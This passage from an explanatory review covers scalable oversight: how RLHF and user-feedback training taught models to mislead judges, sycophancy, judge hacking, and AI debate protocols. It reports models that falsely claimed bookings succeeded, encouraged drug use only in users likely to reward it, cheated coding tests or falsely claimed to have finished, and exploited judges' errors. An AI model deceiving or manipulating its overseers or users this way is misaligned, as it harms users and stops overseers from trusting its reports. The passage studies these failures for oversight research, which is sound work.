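The outputs had changed instead. The original question-answering model sometimes revealed its errors by starting to defend one answer and finishing with the other. The trained model argued for the same answer throughout and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotation. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, and its incorrect programs could pass all of those tests. In one case, its program passed 26.8 percent of the official tests and the original model's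 passed 58.3 percent, but the reviewer caught only the original model's mistake.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors harder to see.

### Whether the right answer was within reach

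A model can win more approval in two ways. Suppose it answers correctly with probability a, and the judge approves correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The approval rate is

a·t + (1 − a)·f.

Suppose a model answers correctly a fraction a of the time, and a judge approves correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. A small increase in a raises overall approval by t − f times that increase, while a small increase in f raises it by 1 − a times that increase. If the model has no means of finding the right answer, a cannot rise. If the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, t equals f, and raising a does not increase approval. In either case, training can increase approval only by making the answers more persuasive.

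Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that both conditions held in the reading task. The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the average length. They estimate that around 87 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

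They then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model that could read all of it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, while in the original it had stayed at about 50. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to little better than chance. They found milder faults in the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs.

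Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers don't have time to read long texts either. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained could not read the story. Developers would normally fix that, so the effect sizes in the table are poor estimates of what standard RLHF does.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, and its results still need explaining. The judges could read the passage, and the model had never seen their verdicts, yet its wrong answers convinced them far more often than before training. The model had learned to persuade a reward model, and what it learned also worked on people. The repaired experiment also shows that training produces correct answers when the model can find them and the reward model can recognise them. Tasks at the limit of both the model's and the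 judge's abilities may resemble the original set-up more than the repaired one.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, as opposed to paid labelers, has produced misleading models in practice. Carroll had studied this himself in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models simulate its users. The simulated users rated conversations up or down, the researchers trained the model on the ratings, and the updated model then held new conversations.

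In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that users could not see. Users tended to give a poor rating if the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a second, which resembled therapy, the assistant learned to encourage users who wanted support for plans such as taking drugs or stealing. In a third, it left out the drawbacks of harmful actions that users were considering. In the fourth, it agreed with users' political views, however extreme. Similar behaviour appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

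Few real users would reward a model for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with only 2 percent of users doing so. They also gave the model a short description of each user. The model learned to encourage drug use in the 2 percent while giving everyone else sensible advice, even when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

Pooling many people's ratings protects against a weakness that only a few of them have, unless the model can recognise those few. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the average rating from susceptible users, who make up a fraction p of the total, by g and lowers the average rating from everyone else by l. If the model can't tell the groups apart, encouragement raises the overall average only when p·g is greater than (1 − p)·l. At p = 0.02, g would have to be more than 49 times l. If the model can tell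 them apart, encouraging only the susceptible users raises the overall average whenever g is positive, no matter how few they are.

The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety benchmarks. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change after training, and did not change at all when only 2 percent of users were susceptible.

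The users were all simulated, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. The researchers call one of the four settings unrealistic. The results therefore show what training does if some people reward bad advice, but not how many people do. Paid labelers are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it and so can exploit only the weaknesses labelers share.

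### Sycophancy

The most familiar shared weakness is a preference for agreement. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell people what they believe or want to hear, at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. It also found that in the human comparisons used to train such assistants, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimizing against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful. Wen and colleagues point out that Sharma's team had instructed a model to mislead people in their human study, so that study shows what can mislead people but not what ordinary training produces.

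Training can turn labelers' slight preference for agreement, which would be hard to notice in any one verdict, into a strong tendency that is obvious to the model's users. Suppose labelers choose the agreeable answer 55 percent of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. A reward model fitted to their choices will score agreement higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. By the earlier formula for the KL penalty, training then multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β). A model that originally agreed half the time would agree 88 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and 98 percent of the time at β = 0.05.

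In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company wrote that the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

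OpenAI's automated evaluations found no problem with the update, and the users who tried it in a limited test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. The users' approval was a form of the same signal that had helped cause the sycophancy, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment separating their effects, so it is uncertain exactly how much the ratings contributed. The problem came to light quickly because users posted examples online, and flattery is easy to recognise when it is aimed at someone else.

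More recent measurements suggest that sycophancy persists. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models from five families at successive stages of training. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. When the user named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

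Human approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations, and Yao and colleagues included that stage in their comparison. If models already give way to users after it, raters' preferences may have strengthened the habit but did not start it. Yao and colleagues also distinguish a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five main ways in which researchers have measured sycophancy and note that the research does not examine how people perceive the responses. A model that changes its answer because the user has made a good point is behaving well, but a simple count of changed answers would not distinguish this from flattery.

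A related fault appears in larger commercial models. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that the models' developers published in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. A model can win approval on such tasks only by appearing to succeed. The figures don't establish that training on approval caused the behaviour.

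### AI judges as a measurable stand-in

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, and nobody has followed hundreds of them through repeated rounds of training. AI judges are cheap, and researchers can count every mistake on mathematics problems with known answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used AI judges to study judge hacking, in which a system gets a better verdict by exploiting the judge's errors instead of improving its own output.

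Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school-level word problems. The reward came from an AI judge that rated how likely a proposed solution was to be correct. The judge was given the problem and the solution, but not the right answer. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and stayed fixed during training. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The share of answers to these problems that the judges accepted rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it.

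The next table shows the results for the smaller model, which answered 33 percent of the new problems correctly before training. The second column is the probability that the judge initially scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Initial ranking accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, at first and late in training | Model's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.5% | 16%, 47% | 33% |
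| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84.4% | 27%, 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.2% | 28%, 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 82.9% | 27%, 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 76.2% | 45%, 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 75.9% | 43%, 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74.0% | 45%, 99% | 9% |

When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, it finished at 32 percent. The model gained little even from a perfect judge, but its falls to 9 and 2 percent are hard to attribute to anything except the flawed judges. The larger model gained about 5 points when rewarded for correct answers, so the judges' errors do seem to explain its lack of progress with them.

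The accepted mistakes looked ordinary. The best judge in the study accepted one answer in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Wang mainly asked whether hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on its advantage over the model it supervises. Judges with higher initial ranking accuracy were less deeply hacked by the end (rank correlation −0.69). The size of the advantage did not predict how soon hacking began. Hacking began 3.5 times sooner by the main measure when the 3-billion-parameter judge supervised the small model than when the 7-billion-parameter judge supervised the larger one, even though the 3-billion-parameter judge had the larger advantage. Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

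The experiment hardly covers the case of most concern for alignment, in which the judge is much weaker than the system it supervises. Only one judge was smaller than the model being trained, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did.

Unlike people, these judges each gave a one-word verdict without reasoning and used the same standard throughout training. A person who had approved hundreds of solutions might start checking the sums, or get bored and check less. Wang's judges also rated every training answer directly, which avoided the further errors that a reward model adds in RLHF. The percentages therefore can't predict how often people would be fooled. The broad pattern is more likely to hold for people, since it requires only a judge that accepts some wrong answers and a system that can find more of them.

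### The mistakes that survive review

Wang had Claude Opus 5.5 write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, then checked the figures and numbers and read the answer samples. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a much more ambitious version of this arrangement, in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe, and people review it. They argue that this could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

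Bowkis and colleagues start from the fuzzy tasks described earlier, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. Training on reviewers' approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, and reviewers have no practice spotting these. In one example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being examined that it is in a test. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed, but a mistaken safety assessment might be discovered only after a dangerous system was in use.

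A simple calculation shows the effect of the concentration of errors. Suppose an agent makes 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. Suppose also that each round of training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Share that reviewers catch | Mistakes they miss |
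|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82% | 18 |
| After one round | 9 | 9 | 50% | 9 |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% | 7.4 |

Reviewers catch a much smaller share of the mistakes that remain, but they also miss fewer in total, so concentration alone doesn't make the research worse. But reviewers who find almost nothing may conclude that almost nothing is wrong. If they assume they still catch 82 percent of mistakes, they will infer from the 1.6 they find after two rounds that they missed about 0.4, when they actually missed 7.4.

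The work gets worse if training also creates subtle mistakes, for example by turning obvious errors into disguised ones. Wen's programming model did something like this when its wrong programs became harder to read, and the models in Wang's study produced more wrong answers that their judges accepted. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument without measurements, and it is unknown how often training would create such mistakes in research.

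More time clearly helps reviewers on QuALITY questions. Three minutes is very little for a 5,000-token passage, and people without a time limit supplied the answers that QuALITY counts as correct. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, and nobody knows how much of the increase in errors an hour per question would remove. Extra time helps reviewers only if the material contains the evidence they need. It is also expensive, and agents can produce research faster than people can read it.

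Better tools can also help. The full set of official tests exposed every program that Wen's study counted as wrong, so reviewers who had those tests would not have accepted these programs. The reviewers' own few tests missed the errors because the model had learned to pass tests of that kind. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to find flaws. It identifies deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their trained model. Bowkis and colleagues consider well-chosen judges, clearer interfaces and structured deliberation, and expect them to fall short because human judgment is fundamentally limited, though they mostly assert this rather than demonstrate it. They are more hopeful about breaking hard judgments into easier ones, as debate tries to do, but warn that some of the pieces will still be hard to judge.

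Retraining the reward model on fresh examples corrects a fault when the labelers can see it. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings of the latest model's conversations in every round, but the harmful behaviour kept growing because the users rating them could not see the failed bookings either.

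## How debate is meant to protect the judge, and where the judge's errors enter

Debate rewards a second AI system for pointing out faults that the judge would otherwise miss, such as the failed bookings. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two systems to argue against each other before a human judge, so that people could supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

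### The rules of the game

In a debate, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, so one wins exactly when the other loses. Developers train both systems on the verdicts, and can use two copies of one model to keep them evenly matched. After training, a user needs only the opening answer, because a system trained this way should open with something it could defend.

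In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument that decides the answer, not a full list of each place's advantages. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should have lost, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

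Unlike opposing lawyers, the two systems choose their own positions and may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The hope is that training ends with both telling the truth as convincingly as they can, since a lie gives the opponent something to expose.

### From 64 numbers to one

Counting prime numbers shows more exactly how a debate can shrink a question. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64. Suppose Alice says there are 19, and the judge doesn't want to check all 64 numbers. Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on.

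| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

The judge now has to decide only whether 51 is prime. It isn't, because 51 is 3 × 17, so Alice loses. The same procedure would settle a count over about a trillion numbers in 40 splits, and the judge would still check only some additions and one number. If Alice gives the true count at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

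Alice's false count must contain an error somewhere, but she can choose where to put it. Many people would take 51 for a prime at a glance. If the judge makes that mistake, Alice can win by putting her error there, even if Bob plays perfectly and the judge is right about every other number in the range.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support this claim with an analogy from the theory of computation, and think it should be tested for each kind of question.

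A judge H reads a question q and some statements, then says yes or no. A judge working alone can settle only questions for which H(q) is correct. If one system proposes an answer x, the judge says yes when some x makes H(q, x) true. If a second system can reply with y, the first system wins only if it has an x for which H(q, x, y) is true for every possible y. Each further turn adds another condition of this kind. Irving and colleagues point out that with enough turns, a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take an astronomically long time.

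The theorem assumes that H never makes a mistake and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. But the formula also suggests how debate could protect a judge who does make mistakes. Suppose Alice can choose among 1,000 false answers, each open to k good replies, and the judge fails to accept any given reply with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A false answer is safe for Alice only if all k replies would fail. The chance that she has at least one safe false answer is

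1 − (1 − 0.1ᵏ)¹⁰⁰⁰.

With one good reply to each falsehood, this is practically certain. The probability falls to 63 percent with three good replies and to 1 percent with five. Selecting for approval is therefore much less dangerous when an opponent can also select the reply that works best on this judge.

The calculation depends on the failures being independent. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the judge may reject all five replies for the same reason, making five no better than one. They also worry about subjects the judge has never studied. In a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, the judge may end up checking a small logical step full of unknown terms. The judge may be able to do this, but might also miss a hidden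 flaw. They write that it would be fine for a debate to end in an honest admission of ignorance, but that successful lies could be disastrous.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied the question with a simple mathematical judge. In their "feature debates", the world is a long list of facts, and each turn truthfully reveals one. The judge updates on each fact without considering why the debater chose it. Telling the truth wins if a few facts settle the question and there is time to reveal them. It can fail if the answer depends on many facts, because a debater can pick unrepresentative ones or stall.

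Suppose 80 of 101 coins show heads. Alice says that most show heads, Bob says that most show tails, and each may reveal ten coins. Alice reveals ten heads and Bob reveals ten tails, so the judge has no reason to prefer the true answer. If the question had been about one particular coin, Alice could have revealed it and won.

The prime-counting game avoids this problem because Alice has to commit to a total that Bob can challenge piece by piece. Irving and colleagues suggest handling other evidence the same way, with one debater summarizing it and the other attacking any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works for evidence that people weigh informally.

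### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob could follow Alice's error down to 51 because he knew the true count for every range. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when Bob lacks such knowledge. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into parts so that at least one must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows this is false, but to know which interval to challenge he would have to find a factor, and Alice can keep subdividing whichever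 one he picks.

If one of ten claims is false at each of five levels and Bob has to guess which, he reaches the flaw in one debate out of 100,000. The judge can't accept Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because he could say the same about any long argument, including a correct one, so lying becomes easier than refuting the lie. The PSPACE theorem doesn't cover this problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the factor. The problem isn't only theoretical, since obfuscation also arose unplanned in the earlier experiments that Barnes reported.

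In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob checks the steps and points to a wrong one, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the task itself, however much the opponent uses.

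The drawback is that the written argument can be very long. Suppose an AI can solve a problem in 1,000 steps that mean nothing to a person, and each corresponds to 1,000 steps that a person could check. Alice then has to write out a million steps. If Bob picked one of her 1,000 steps and she expanded only that one, she would have to write only 2,000. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, this brings the problem back, because Bob may not know which step to pick. The post explores letting Bob test Alice with related problems whose solutions he has planted, and gives cases where this works and others where it fails.

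### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then says whether Bob's probability for the claim under discussion is too high or too low, and chooses which subclaim to break down next. She earns a reward if Bob's later probabilities move in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question, and Bob's earlier probability is compared with that answer instead.

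Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. Bob can say that each has a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains little by hiding the flaw. If she does the same again at the next level, his error falls to about 0.01 and she gains almost nothing. Bob therefore no longer loses when he can't find the flaw.

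But Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument by doubting every part of it a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a δ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ·δ chance of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. The conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all 100 steps of an argument, as in a mathematical proof, ρ is 100.

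A correct but unstable argument loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one, and they suggest leaving mathematical proofs to software that can check them. Without stability the protocol is less useful, but an honest Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice. The definition of stability in the 2025 version of the paper made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects this.

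The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs the strategy by repeatedly comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The bound on the strategy's size contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

### Arguments that depend on too few claims

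A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), handles the same class of problems more simply. Alice says which of her subclaims are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that reflect how much the conclusion depends on each one, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

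Suppose a statistical assumption counts as true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false subclaim by picking at random, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice instead says that 50 do, a single mistake could reverse the majority, and Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive to error.

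If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d levels, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and four levels, this is 1 in 256, whereas checking all 99 subclaims at each level would mean checking about 96 million claims. Repeating the debate raises the chance of catching the lie. The prime-counting argument has a sensitivity of 2 at each of its six splits, so the guaranteed chance of catching a false count is only 1 in 64. If Bob can't count primes himself, this is no better than checking one of the 64 numbers at random.

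The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and because its guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that, in general, no protocol can work with substantially fewer judgments if it treats the human judge as a black box that only answers questions.

Neither protocol models a mistaken judge, because both define the truth about the final question as whatever the judge answers. If the judge thinks 51 is prime, 51 counts as prime. Even if a judge wrongly rejects only 1 percent of true final claims, an honest Alice loses 1 percent of her debates, which is more than twice the 0.4 percent (1 in 256) that the theorem guarantees a dishonest Alice will lose. If a dishonest Alice can make her lies end in claims that the judge wrongly accepts, the guarantee no longer holds.

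Stability gives some protection against isolated mistakes. Misreading one of the 99 papers will not change what the majority supports, but a judge who doesn't recognise a statistical fault common to the whole field may misread dozens of papers in the same direction.

### A judge who is wrong on a small share of questions

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human as an oracle H that receives a question x and returns an answer, possibly with some randomness. Asking the same question again doesn't remove systematic errors, so Irving assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions H gets wrong.

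He then lets Bob, the critic, choose a rule that marks certain questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

In the prime-counting game, let μ give equal weight to the 64 numbers and let ε be 1/64, so that Bob may replace the answer for one number. If the judge thinks that 51 is prime, Bob corrects that answer and Alice's false count of 19 fails. But Bob could also defeat a true count, even if the judge knows every prime. He could change the answer for 53 to "not prime", and an honest Alice who had said 18 would lose. She has to make a claim that still holds if one answer is wrong, such as "between 17 and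 19".

A rule covering every possible question is far too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggests instead using a frozen copy of Bob to determine, for each question, whether Bob would overwrite the answer. The judge's side can sample questions from μ to check that the copy doesn't choose to overwrite too often. But the copy has to work out in advance how to treat every part of the debate, which could be very hard. Irving is also not confident about what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

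### Ordinary questions and the questions debates end in

The model depends heavily on the choice of μ. This could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally have to answer, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions that debates end in once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving stresses that the two can be very different.

Suppose a developer tests a judge on 10,000 ordinary questions and finds 100 wrong answers, an error rate of 1 percent. The developer then trains two systems to debate before this judge, and the systems learn to steer every debate towards questions like those 100. The judge's error rate on ordinary questions is still 1 percent, but the judge is now wrong in every debate. Alice's choice of 51 worked the same way, since a judge who is wrong only about 51 is wrong about 1.6 percent of the numbers from 1 to 64.

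More generally, if no question is more than c times as common in debates as it is under μ, the judge's error rate in debates is at most c·ε. When ε is 1 percent, this bound guarantees nothing once c reaches 100. Debaters who choose one question out of a trillion can easily push c above 100.

Bob's power to overwrite answers doesn't solve the problem either. If every debate ends in the same 1 percent of ordinary questions, Bob may be able to overwrite all the answers that matter. Debate would then be useless, because Alice couldn't win with a true answer any more than with a false one.

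An early experiment by Irving and colleagues is a small example of how a judge's errors can concentrate in a few kinds of case. Two programs disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing pixels to a neural network that served as judge. The judge's overall accuracy was 88.9 percent with debate, compared with 59.4 percent when it saw six random pixels. Its errors with random pixels were spread somewhat haphazardly over the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The researchers attributed this to a rule that let the programs reveal only bright pixels. Without the rule, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

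Developers could instead measure the judge's errors on the induced distribution. As Irving notes, they always know this distribution because they can read the final questions from the trained systems' debates. But further training changes those questions, so a judge who passed the test last month may face different ones now. With either distribution, developers are still assuming that the judge is right on all but a fraction ε of questions.

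Another approach is to count errors within a single argument. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use one AI that proves its answers to a verifier, without an opponent. One condition for their method to work is that the conclusion still holds if a small fraction of the human answers it relies on are corrupted. This condition doesn't require comparing the argument's questions with everything people are normally asked, but it still fails if the judge is wrong about most of the questions in the argument.

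### Can anyone measure ε?

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no ground truth to compare human answers against.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes give more accurate answers, for example when larger, more expert teams take more time. Comparing these answers with ordinary ones gives developers some idea of ε if they also know μ, which is hard to know. Alternatively, though Irving admitted this option "isn't amazing", they could set ε based on usefulness, raising it until the system stops making progress on a task and then lowering it a little.

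I don't think either answer meets the objection. Comparing a hurried judge with a careful team measures the errors that the team avoids, but misses any that both make. Setting ε by usefulness shows how much error the protocol can tolerate and still be useful, but the judge may well make more errors than that.

Dai also worried about how Bob would use his power. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops, with an oracle that can answer this for every program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to any one program, so Bob could overwrite all of those and stay within his limit. Alice would then win only if she could prove her claim without the oracle. Dai asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question. He does in the version with a frozen copy, so the worry seems to apply there. It is less serious if the questions that bear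 on a claim are a large share of μ, but that limits the method to a narrow subject.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation can push their errors in a chosen direction. In the model, the judge's answer to a question is fixed apart from random variation, but a debater who can flatter or exhaust the judge may create new errors as well as find existing ones. Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal relied on short statements and an opponent who would expose such attempts, but these safeguards work only if the judge is still willing to listen to the opponent.

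### The case for a jury

An obvious defence against debaters finding one judge's mistakes is to use several judges who make different ones. Irving and colleagues listed a majority vote among randomly chosen judges as a possible remedy for belief bias, and suggested giving more weight to people who prove better at judging. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue for diverse juries.

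A jury, like a panel of labelers, removes only the errors that its members don't share. If each juror is wrong on 1 percent of ordinary questions and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong on about 1 question in 3,400, and a majority of seven on about 1 in 3 million.

To win with a lie, debaters have to find a mistake that most jurors share, and the fewer such mistakes there are, the harder they have to search. Drawing the jurors at random after the debate would also stop the systems from tailoring their arguments to particular people, as the model did when it encouraged drug use only in users likely to reward it. But there may still be a question that most jurors get wrong, and debaters under enough optimization pressure could steer every debate to it, so using a jury sets no limit on how often the judge's errors decide the outcome.

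Jurors also need to differ in what misleads them, which is harder to recruit for than age or nationality. A jury that mixed philosophers with other people, for example, would still be prone to order effects. Developers who can't afford human juries may turn to panels of AI judges, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training methods may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. Seven copies of one model could make nearly the same errors as a single copy.

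## Debate experiments with human and AI judges

The theory does not establish how often real judges pick the true side of a debate. Researchers have measured this with human and AI judges by staging debates on questions whose answers they know and counting the correct verdicts. More recently, they have used the verdicts to train the debaters.

### A story the judge has not read

Many of the experiments use QuALITY, the collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. The researcher Julian Michael explains the usual design in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Two debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argue for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who has not read it. The debaters can quote from the story, and the judge knows that the quotations are genuine. A judge who guesses will be right 50 percent of the time.

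Judges might do better than guessing after any contact with someone who has read the story, so researchers use consultancy as the baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single consultant who has read the story argues for one answer, which is right half the time. Michael describes this as a stand-in for RLHF, in which the judge hears only from the system that is rewarded for winning the judge's approval. The quiz in which Claude argued for right and wrong answers equally often was effectively a consultancy.

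Debate looks better against a baseline in which a single AI adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer than against one in which the adviser chooses its answer. Suppose the adviser would answer 80 percent of the questions correctly. By always believing the adviser, a judge would be right 80 percent of the time if the adviser chose the answers, but only 50 percent of the time if a coin toss did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses "open consultancy", in which the adviser argues for the answer it has chosen.

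### From no benefit to a large one

The first results came from two 2022 studies in which Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions, in debates of one or two turns. The arguments did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges who had not read the whole text.

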